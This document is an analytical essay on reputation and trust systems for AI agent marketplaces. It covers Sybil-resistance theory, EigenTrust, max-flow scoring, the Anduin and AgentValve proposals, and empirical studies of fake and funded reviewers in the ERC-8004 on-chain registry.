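Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than dues. Established members must expect to do better than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again under a new identity. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer something from newcomers to established members. In theory, if everyone stopped cooperating forever after the first act of cheating, nobody would dare to cheat and newcomers could be safe to trust, but a single malicious member or typing error would then end all cooperation.

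By this reasoning, a discount on a new translator's first jobs is a better form of dues than a limit on the size of those jobs, because the importer gains what the translator gives up. However, a discount doesn't limit what the importer can lose on a bad translation.

Online communities imposed dues on newcomers without drawing on the theory. On eBay in the 1990s, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to an established buyer at once. People who traded cards for the game Magic expected newcomers to send their cards first. Friedman and Resnick also describe a support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. After a girl deceived the group for months, a coordinator began checking that members were such parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

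An entry fee can replace dues, but it is hard to set when members differ in wealth. In the same example, an honest member expects to gain about 10 over its stay, so if it values a unit of money as much as a unit of those gains, it will pay at most about 10 to join. For a wealthy member who values money only a hundredth as much, the fee must exceed 111 to make cheating and rejoining under a new name unprofitable. Any fee that deters the wealthy cheat therefore excludes the poorer honest member. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one unchangeable pseudonym per community, an early form of the personhood credential.

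### EigenTrust

Friedman and Resnick assumed that everyone sees an accurate history. In practice, a history consists largely of participants' reports about each other, and an attacker's false identities can file reports too. EigenTrust, an algorithm Stanford researchers designed in the early 2000s for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to reports from participants with high scores.

Each participant *i* subtracts its bad experiences with participant *j* from its good ones and counts a negative result as zero. It then divides by its total for all participants, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. Call the share that goes to *j* *c*~*ij*~. The algorithm starts with a rough set of scores and repeats the following calculation until they stop changing:

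*t*~*j*~ = (1 − *a*) × Σ~*i*~ *c*~*ij*~ *t*~*i*~ + *a* × *p*~*j*~

Here *t*~*j*~ is the score of *j*. The second term sends a fraction *a* of all trust back to a few participants that the network's designers chose in advance. If there are ten of them, *p*~*j*~ is one tenth for each and zero for everyone else.

Suppose honest participants give 2% of their trust to a group of false identities that trust only each other. With *a* = 0, trust that enters the group never leaves, and the group eventually holds all of it. With *a* = 0.2, the group's share *s* settles where

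*s* = 0.8 × [*s* + 0.02 × (1 − *s*)]

which gives 7.4%. More false identities only divide the 7.4% among more names. Circulating trust inside the group still pays, though. If the group passed all its trust back to honest participants, it would hold only 1.6%.

Participants gain nothing by whitewashing in EigenTrust, because a terrible record and no record both result in zero trust. EigenTrust therefore also puts newcomers at a disadvantage until they earn trust. The chosen participants, whom everyone has to trust from the start, act as an authority.

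### Why one score for everyone fails

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no useful symmetric reputation system can resist Sybil attacks. Traupman explains that a system is symmetric if relabelling the participants leaves their reputations unchanged. Reputations then depend only on the pattern of ratings, and no participant gets special treatment. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026), Xia and Wang classify scores like PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages, as symmetric.

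An attacker can exploit the symmetry by copying the whole market:

1. Suppose the system ranks an honest translator first and the attacker somewhere below.
2. The attacker creates a false identity for every participant and has these identities rate each other exactly as the real participants do.
3. The ratings now form two identical halves. The honest translator and its copy have the same position in their halves, so a symmetric system must give them the same score.
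4. The attacker controls the copy and so has an identity that ties with the best translator in the market.

The only symmetric systems that resist the attack give everyone the same score, which makes them useless for choosing between participants. The attack requires only free identities, which Douceur had shown are hard to prevent without an authority.

A system can break the symmetry by starting from the participant who asks. The importer's trusted contacts are all in the real half, so the translator's copy scores zero if no chain of trust leads from them to the copied half. According to Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, Cheng and Friedman also proved that certain asymmetric systems are Sybil-proof. Asymmetry alone doesn't guarantee this. In the EigenTrust example, the participants chosen by the designers break the symmetry, yet false identities still raised the attacker's share from 1.6%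 to 7.4%.

### A thousand identities behind one link

Maximum flow is an asymmetric method that treats trust like water in pipes. Each link has a capacity, and a seller's score is the most trust that can flow from the buyer to the seller.

Suppose the importer trusts its freight agent up to 10 and its customs agent up to 8. The freight agent trusts an honest translator up to 6. The customs agent trusts the same translator up to 4, and an attacker's agent up to 3. The honest translator's score is 6 + 4 = 10. The attacker then creates a thousand false translators, and its agent trusts each of them up to 1,000. All trust that reaches them has to pass through the link from the customs agent to the attacker's agent, which has a capacity of 3, so the thousand translators together can receive only 3.

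A theorem guarantees this. The maximum flow between two points equals the smallest total capacity of any cut, meaning a set of links whose removal would separate them. As with SybilLimit's attack edges, only more trust from an honest participant can raise the limit.

The limit of 3 applies to the total only if the system calculates all the flows together. If it scores each translator separately, each of the thousand can score 3, because each calculation starts with the network's full capacity. None would outrank the honest translator, which scores 10, but they could crowd out honest newcomers that score 1 or 2.

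An attacker can also harm a rival whose score depends on it. If the importer's trust in an honest translator came partly through the attacker's agent, the attacker could lower the translator's score by withdrawing that link, without creating any false identities.

### Anduin: payments as evidence

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures trust by what buyers have already paid. The researchers collected 66 million payments from 23 March to 26 August 2026 over x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web service as part of its request. The payments came from 162,882 buyers and totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. The researchers did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that dominates these payments.

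To rate an unfamiliar translator for the importer, Anduin looks for another buyer who has paid both the translator and a provider that the importer has also paid. The amount of each payment limits how much it can add to the rating. An attacker can create both the other buyer and the translator, and move money between them for a fee of about $0.017 per payment. But the false buyer counts only if it pays a provider that the importer already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. If the attacker pays such providers *m* dollars in total, its translator's rating can't exceed *m*, however many false buyers share the payments.

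Plain maximum flow was secure but ranked sellers badly, because for 78% of buyers, several sellers tied. So Ramji and colleagues also tested an amplified version, which counts the importer's payments to a provider once for each other buyer who connects that provider to the translator. The limit of *m* still holds, because the attacker's own payments to honest providers count only once.

The researchers tested the ratings on 813 buyers who paid an established provider for the first time in the 30 days after 21 June. Anduin had to predict which provider each buyer would pay, using the previous 90 days of payments. They then calculated the cheapest way to push a false provider up all 813 buyers' lists.

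| Ranking method | Buyer's next provider came first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total use by all buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of buyers with a provider in common | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The second row shows the usual rule behind "customers who bought this also bought". Amplified flow predicts almost as well and makes first place about 23 times as expensive. First place then costs $8,259, which is 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent. The advantage shrinks further down the list, where a place in the top 25 costs about 1.3% of their spending, so an agent that reads 25 entries before choosing gets much less protection than one that takes the first. Reaching first place with only the largest buyer costs $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer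 spent.

Anduin also rates each provider separately. After paying for one high rating, an attacker could use its false buyers to give other false providers the same rating for little more than transaction fees.

The cost figures hold only if the attacker doesn't own any provider the buyer already uses. An attacker who ran a useful one-cent currency converter could acquire many genuine customers. Whatever the attacker's false buyers paid the converter would then return to the attacker, and the limit would fail. The figures also count the full price of the attacker's purchases from honest providers, although the attacker may be able to use or resell what it bought.

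A correct prediction also doesn't mean that the provider did good work. Anduin predicts whom buyers will pay, so a bad French translator could rank highly for years if the buyers can't read French.

### AgentValve: a limit on payments

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, use trust capacity to limit how much money a buyer's agent can send. Before a payment of $5, the agent must find one or more paths of trust to the seller with $5 of free capacity between them. A program on a blockchain checks the paths, transfers the money and reserves the capacity, so that no other payment can use it in the meantime. The buyer's later report decides what happens next:

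| Buyer's report | Reserved capacity | Direct trust from buyer to seller |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Becomes free again | Rises by $5 |
| Neutral, or no report before the deadline | Becomes free again | Stays the same |
| Negative | Disappears | Stays the same |

Because payments reserve capacity, the limit applies to all of an attacker's identities combined. If honest agents extend two $10 links to an attacker's group, the group can put at most $20 of their money at risk at any moment.

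A new seller can pay a non-refundable fee to get its first capacity from a "trust root", an agent that the system assumes to be honest. A seller who pays $20 can receive payments worth up to $20 at a time, and an attacker who splits the same fee among twenty names still gets $20 of capacity in total. Newcomers therefore pay Friedman and Resnick's dues in money, though somebody has to choose the trust roots.

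Malicious buyers are a separate threat, because their negative reports destroy capacity that honest agents need. Zhang and colleagues prove that the capacity destroyed is at most the attacker's payments to honest agents times one less than the maximum path length. With paths of up to six links, $100 in payments could destroy at most $500 of capacity. The attacker may get some of the $100 back through refunds, so the bound doesn't set a minimum cost for the attack.

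In tests, two simple policies, one based on the number of positive reports and the other on their value, allowed 10,000 times as much exposure with 10,000 false identities as with one, while AgentValve's limit stayed the same. The mathematics guarantees this result, so the tests mainly confirm that the software follows the design.

Strict limits also block honest trade. The researchers built a network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments across it. For 44 of them, no combination of paths had enough capacity. With up to eight paths of ten links each, AgentValve accepted 50. It accepted all 100 in a denser simulated network of 8,192 agents, so a larger market might have less trouble. Fees are another obstacle, because a typical payment costs $0.04 to $0.21 to process on Ethereum, several times the one-cent median in Anduin's data.

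The limit caps losses at any one moment but not over time. If the importer doesn't notice a reversed liability clause before the deadline, the capacity becomes free again and the translator can repeat the fraud. A patient seller can also earn a larger limit before cheating. Ten honest $10 jobs, all with positive reports, add $100 of direct trust, which the seller can then abuse in a single $100 job. Someone who wants only to disrupt the market can repeatedly reserve capacity and let the deadline pass.

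### A good record in the wrong skill

All these systems give a seller either one score per buyer or one score shared by all buyers. But a translator may be excellent with menus and poor with contracts. Xia and Wang studied whether a separate score for each skill would help. They used published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps, and treated each of seven apps as a skill.

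The best single agent completed 48.8% of 168 tasks. Choosing the best agent for each app raised this to 54.2%. Xia and Wang chose those agents using the same results they used to measure the gain, so the gain could hardly have been negative, and some of it may be luck. On a harder set of tasks, where they report an average score instead of the share of tasks completed, the gain was only one percentage point.

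Separate scores leave little evidence for each skill, so a system may borrow evidence from related ones. Suppose an agent has completed *n* jobs in the skill the buyer needs, with an average score of *x*, and *k* jobs in a related skill, with an average score of *y*. If related jobs count one tenth as much, its estimated score is

(*n* × *x* + 0.1 × *k* × *y*) / (*n* + 0.1 × *k*)

For an agent that has never tried the needed skill, *n* is zero and the estimate is *y*. A single perfect job in an easy skill therefore gives it a perfect score in a hard one. Xia and Wang showed this with an attacker that had a perfect record in a note-taking app and no ability with phone tasks. The system gave it the phone tasks, and the loss in competence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0 to 0.94. A whitewasher could do the same under a new name.

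Limiting easy jobs or giving them less weight does not help, because both *k* and the weight cancel out when *n* is zero. The effective defence was to ignore related skills until an agent had attempted at least one job in the needed skill. An attacker can get around this rule by failing one phone task and then completing 64 note-taking jobs perfectly, which brings its estimate back to 6.4/7.4, or 0.86. After two failures, 64 jobs were no longer enough.

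The study covers only tasks that a program can check. Xia and Wang explicitly leave out translation, where a buyer's opinion may be the only evidence.

### The price for newcomers, outsiders and new models

All of these schemes put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Anduin can't rate a translator until a buyer with some connection to the importer has paid that translator, and it can't show a new buyer any ratings. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list, but this brings back the gatekeeper that an open market was meant to avoid.

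Personal scores are also hard for outsiders to check. If a translator advertises an average of 4.9, a competitor or a court can ask where it came from. Under maximum flow, the same translator might correctly score 10 for the importer and 0 for a bakery with different contacts. A translator that loses work would struggle to find out why. Anduin's ratings also depend on a public record of who paid whom, which a rival could use to learn about the importer's suppliers.

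Reputation fails as a forecast when an agent changes but keeps its name, because the record describes the combination of model and software that produced it. A person's skills rarely change overnight, but an operator can replace an agent's model in minutes. In Xia and Wang's data, the best agent for phone tasks used GPT-4 Turbo and the best for payments used GPT-4o, each with different surrounding software.

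Suppose a translator did 300 jobs, 95% of them well, and then switched to a cheaper model that does 70% well. After 30 more jobs, its overall record is still 92.7%, while its average over the last 50 jobs is 80%. A shorter window shows the change sooner, but it contains less evidence and drops old misconduct faster. In Anduin, ranking providers by 30 days of payments put the right one first for 24.7% of buyers, compared with 12.9% for 15 days and 22.8% for 90.

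Starting a new record with every model would make the forecast more accurate, but it would also let an operator escape a bad record by releasing a new version. A registry could avoid this by keeping two records. One would cover refunds, confidentiality and honest billing, and should carry over when the model changes because these depend mostly on the operator. Accuracy in translating contracts depends heavily on the model, so it belongs in a second record that should restart with each new model. The registry would still need to know when the model has changed, and under schemes such as ANS it relies on the operator to report it.

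## ERC-8004: an open reputation registry in practice

The importer could also look for translate.example's ratings in a record that no single company controls. ERC-8004, the standard for registering agents on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together), also covers ratings and has been live on Ethereum since 29 January 2026. Its authors include Marco De Rossi of the wallet maker MetaMask and Davide Crapis of the Ethereum Foundation, according to The Block's *Ethereum to launch standard for AI agent economy on mainnet this week*.

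### Three registries

The standard describes three registries, each a program that runs on the blockchain. The Identity Registry gives every agent a number and a token that represents ownership. The token points to a registration file, usually stored off the blockchain, with the agent's name, description and service addresses. An owner can sell the token, and the buyer also gets the old owner's record because ratings are attached to the agent's number.

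The Reputation Registry stores each piece of feedback as a record with a numeric rating, optional tags such as "uptime", and a mark if the reviewer later withdrew it. The reviewer can also link to a file with details of the task or a proof of payment. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), only the wallet that submitted a rating can withdraw it, and withdrawn ratings stay visible. A wallet is an account controlled by a private key, and anyone can create as many as they like.

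The Validation Registry would hold the results of independent checks, such as rerunning a job. It is not yet in official use. Alchemy, a company that sells blockchain services, reports that the developers withdrew it to rework it with specialists in secure hardware.

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) had each agent authorise its reviewers when it accepted a task. A participant in the discussion thread objected that this discouraged feedback without stopping Sybil attacks. The version now in use has no such step, so anyone with a wallet may rate any agent, except the agent's owner and the wallets the owner has authorised to manage it. Reviewers don't have to pay a deposit or show that they ever hired the agent.

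A later draft of ERC-8004 on Ethereum's standards site acknowledges that Sybil attacks can still inflate the reputation of fake agents. It leaves it to other developers to build systems that rate the reviewers, and it doesn't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

### Registered but not working

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xiong, Li and colleagues, covers the first two registries on Ethereum and on two blockchains with lower fees, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. The data run to 13 May 2026 and include 173,473 agents and 155,300 feedback records.

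| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

For the third row, the researchers counted services declared in the files. The study's abstract describes these services as live, but a declared service may not respond, so the share of working agents could be lower.

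Many entries are copies. The same description of an AI trading agent appears on 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC. On Ethereum, 1% of wallets hold 58.5% of the agents. Such concentration doesn't always mean that one party runs them all. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses.

Other analyses also found that few registered agents are active. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David) found that 95% of agents on Ethereum had no reviewers by 9 June, the same share as in Xiong and colleagues' data from May. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a third study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which found many registrations but little activity. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) analysed 386,665 identities, more than twice as many as Xiong and colleagues did, but such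 totals are evidently a poor guide to how many agents work.

OB-David also found that ordinary wallets wrote most of the feedback, and concluded that agents rarely rate each other. That evidence is weaker because an agent can use an ordinary wallet too. One reader replied that agents may do most of their business off the blockchain. OB-David agreed that Ethereum's high fees could hide some activity, and pointed to the much larger number of ratings on Base, though most of those ratings are doubtful.

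### Four conditions for a useful score

Xiong and colleagues argue that buyers can rely on an average rating only if:

1. the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale;
2. a few dishonest ratings can't move the average far;
3. each rating reflects a real transaction or task;
4. manipulating the average costs more than the manipulator can gain.

They found that the registry met none of these conditions.

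Reviewers choose their own tags and scales, so an average across tags has no meaning. On Base, ratings tagged "revenues" go up to 4,971, while all 2,946 ratings tagged "trade" are zero. Selecting a single tag doesn't always help, because ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum mix scores out of 5 with scores out of 100.

The registry's summary function calculates an ordinary mean. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, one new rating *v* moves the mean to any target *t* when

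*v* = (*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,045 would reduce its mean to zero, and the registry accepts numbers as low as −10^38. Buyers can protect themselves from this by ignoring values outside 0 to 100, in which case a single rating could lower the mean only to 99.8.

As for the third condition, only 772 records, or 0.5%, included a claimed proof of payment, which the registry doesn't verify, so the researchers looked for payments themselves. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers made no x402-type payment during the study period, and they wrote 94.9% of the feedback. Some may have used a free service or paid another way, but a buyer can't confirm this from the blockchain.

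### What $0.0027 buys

Every blockchain transaction has a fee, called gas. The median fee for submitting one feedback record was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.055 on Ethereum. One record was enough to move the median agent's average score across a threshold of 90.

At these prices, a thousand ratings cost $2.70 on Base, $4.20 on BSC and $55 on Ethereum. One wallet can submit them all, and one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. An attacker who wants the ratings to appear to come from a thousand reviewers needs a thousand wallets and must send each one money for gas. If each transfer costs as much as a rating, the total on Base doubles to $5.40.

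Xiong and colleagues compare the price of one rating, $0.0027, with what agents earn. Among the agents on Base whose payments they could trace, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times as much. An attack is therefore cheap, but not necessarily profitable, because a false rating doesn't give the attacker the agent's income. Most agents earn too little to be worth attacking. The low price will matter more if buyers begin to use these scores for larger contracts.

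### Tracing the reviewers' money

A new wallet needs money for gas fees before it can rate anyone, and the blockchain records where that money came from. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to its first source of funds. They flagged reviewers as Sybils when their wallets shared a source, even on different blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
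| Reviewers flagged | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for the last row: 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%.

The researchers checked the method by examining how groups of reviewers behaved, but did not measure how often it flags honest reviewers. On BSC, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about 74% of all feedback on that blockchain, and nearly three-quarters of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, 80 wallets each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets made no transactions afterwards.

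These examples make coordination very likely in those groups, but they don't give an error rate for the rest. A cryptocurrency exchange can send money to thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet, so the method could flag honest people. Exempting exchanges would protect those customers, but an operator could then use an exchange to fund its false reviewers. The method can also miss Sybils, because it ignores wallets funded by a program on the blockchain. The 80 wallets on Base were funded this way, so the 90.6% apparently leaves them out.

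The motive seems to differ between blockchains. On Ethereum, flagged feedback raised scores by a median of 11 points for agents that also had other ratings, and by 15.9 points for those with a valid file and a declared service, which looks like promotion. On BSC, flagged feedback lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points. On Base it hardly changed them, and flagged reviewers had rated 11,618 agents with no registration file at all. Software that rates every entry automatically would explain this better than an attempt to promote a particular agent. Whatever the motive, the importer can't treat the ratings as thousands of separate opinions.

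### Raw data for others to filter

Defenders of ERC-8004 reply that it was never supposed to produce a finished score. CryptoSlate describes it as a shared record from which marketplaces, insurers and auditors can each calculate their own scores. The summary function requires a list of reviewers, so buyers must choose whose reviews to count. According to RNWY, Crapis expects independent monitoring services, which he calls watchtowers, to deal with fake reviews.

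This defence has some merit. Xiong and colleagues could trace the reviewers only because the data were public, and outsiders can rarely do the same with a private marketplace's ratings. Quicknode already filters feedback by counting only values from 0 to 100 with approved tags, and by giving less weight to wallets with little history. The first rule excludes the rating of −155,045. The second slows down attackers unless they prepare wallets in advance, as with ClawHub's week-old accounts.

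It is hard to filter ratings by what they mean. One record on Base gives an agent a "successRate" of 95. According to Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), the reviewer had examined the agent's registration and card and checked that it responded. The description mentions no completed job. A filter that checks only the tag and whether the value is in range could accept this rating as evidence of good work.

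A filter also cannot make up for missing feedback. Once the flagged feedback is removed, only 3,770 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base have any left, so the importer would usually find none for the translator it was considering.

A list of trusted reviewers avoids most of these problems. Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) sets a common format for feedback and gives reviewers who follow it a chance to join such a list. Anyone who imports the list then relies on whoever maintains it. ERC-8004 can still be useful as a common format and public archive for the reviewers' findings, but someone has to choose the reviewers.

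### Repairs that a Sybil operator can pay for

As with Anduin, an operator that owns both a buyer and a seller can pay itself and lose only the transaction fee. Many proposed fixes fail because they treat such a payment as evidence of a real customer.

| Proposed repair | Can an operator satisfy it by paying itself? |
|---|---|
| Accept a rating only with a verified payment | Yes |
| Give more weight to larger payments | Yes, by sending the same money round repeatedly |
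| Record feedback only after an escrow service releases payment | Yes, for the service's fees |
| Require the seller to lock up a bond | Yes, because its own buyers never complain, but real customers can claim the bond |
| Limit the influence of wallets with a common funder | No, it also has to hide the source of its money |
| Allow one credential per reviewer | No, if the issuer enforces the limit |
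| Count endorsements only from parties the buyer trusts | No |

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a verifiable interaction, such as a completed x402 payment. This would exclude invented payments, but agents could still pay themselves cheaply. A thousand paid ratings on Base would cost about $19.70, compared with $2.70 without payments, at the fee of about $0.017 per payment that Ramji and colleagues used for Anduin.

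The existing data also suggest that payments don't separate honest reviewers from Sybils. On Base, flagged reviewers submitted 713 of the 770 records with a claimed payment (92.6%), the same share as among records with no evidence. Since 669 of the 770 referred to a real transaction, at least 612 of the flagged reviewers' records did too. The people behind those records may have paid themselves or copied someone else's transaction number. They may also have been honest customers of a platform that funded their wallets, in which case the flag is wrong.

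Escrow services hold the buyer's money until the job is done. In the *ERC-8004* thread, Assay Protocol's developers describe a system on Base that submits feedback after each successful settlement. In the same thread, AgentBond's developer proposes a score based on completed jobs and argues that nobody can fake it because every job is a blockchain transaction. But an operator can hire itself thirty times, and all thirty transactions will be genuine. A percentage fee makes this more expensive. If the escrow service kept 5%, creating $1,000 of false business would cost $50.

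AgentBond's other idea is more promising. The seller locks up its own money as a bond, and a dissatisfied customer can receive it if two of three reviewers agree. A real importer could claim the bond even if every earlier job was fake. But the bond has to be large enough to cover the loss, and the reviewers have to be independent and able to read French.

Xiong and colleagues also propose replacing the mean with a median and fixing the scale of each tag. This prevents one extreme number from deciding the result, but an attacker can still outnumber honest reviewers. A rated agent on Base has 4.3 ratings on average, and five false ratings, enough to outweigh four honest ones, cost about 1.4 cents. They therefore want to limit the combined influence of wallets with a common funder, which brings back the problem with exchanges.

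An independent check of an agent's work gives the same result even if the agent paid itself for the job. AgentChain, another project in the thread, lets any observer dispute a computation and stake money on the challenge. The two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step, which takes 11 rounds for a computation of four billion steps, and the program then checks that step. However, this shows only that the agent ran the agreed computation, not that its translation is accurate. Under the draft on Ethereum's site, the agent's owner chooses the validator, so the importer would also need to know that the two are independent.

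*Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* would let reviewers submit feedback without revealing their addresses and prevent them from using a credential twice. Like personhood credentials, these credentials stop Sybils only if nobody can collect several. ERC-8107, a separate draft standard, lets agents sign endorsements of one another, and a buyer can follow those endorsements from agents it already trusts. As with maximum-flow scores, an operator gains nothing by endorsing itself, but honest newcomers are at a disadvantage.

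Penalties also need to follow an agent from one blockchain to another. Xiong and colleagues found no correlation between the scores of 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would link an agent's identities on different blockchains and keep a penalty in place even if the agent later removed the link. An operator could still abandon all those identities and start again with new ones.

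Strict payment rules can also exclude honest firms. One participant in the *ERC-8004* thread describes companies that keep their money with a regulated custodian. The custodian signs payments with its own key, so the registry may credit the transaction history to the custodian, and a company that switches custodians would then lose that history. A Sybil operator avoids this problem because it pays itself from wallets it controls.
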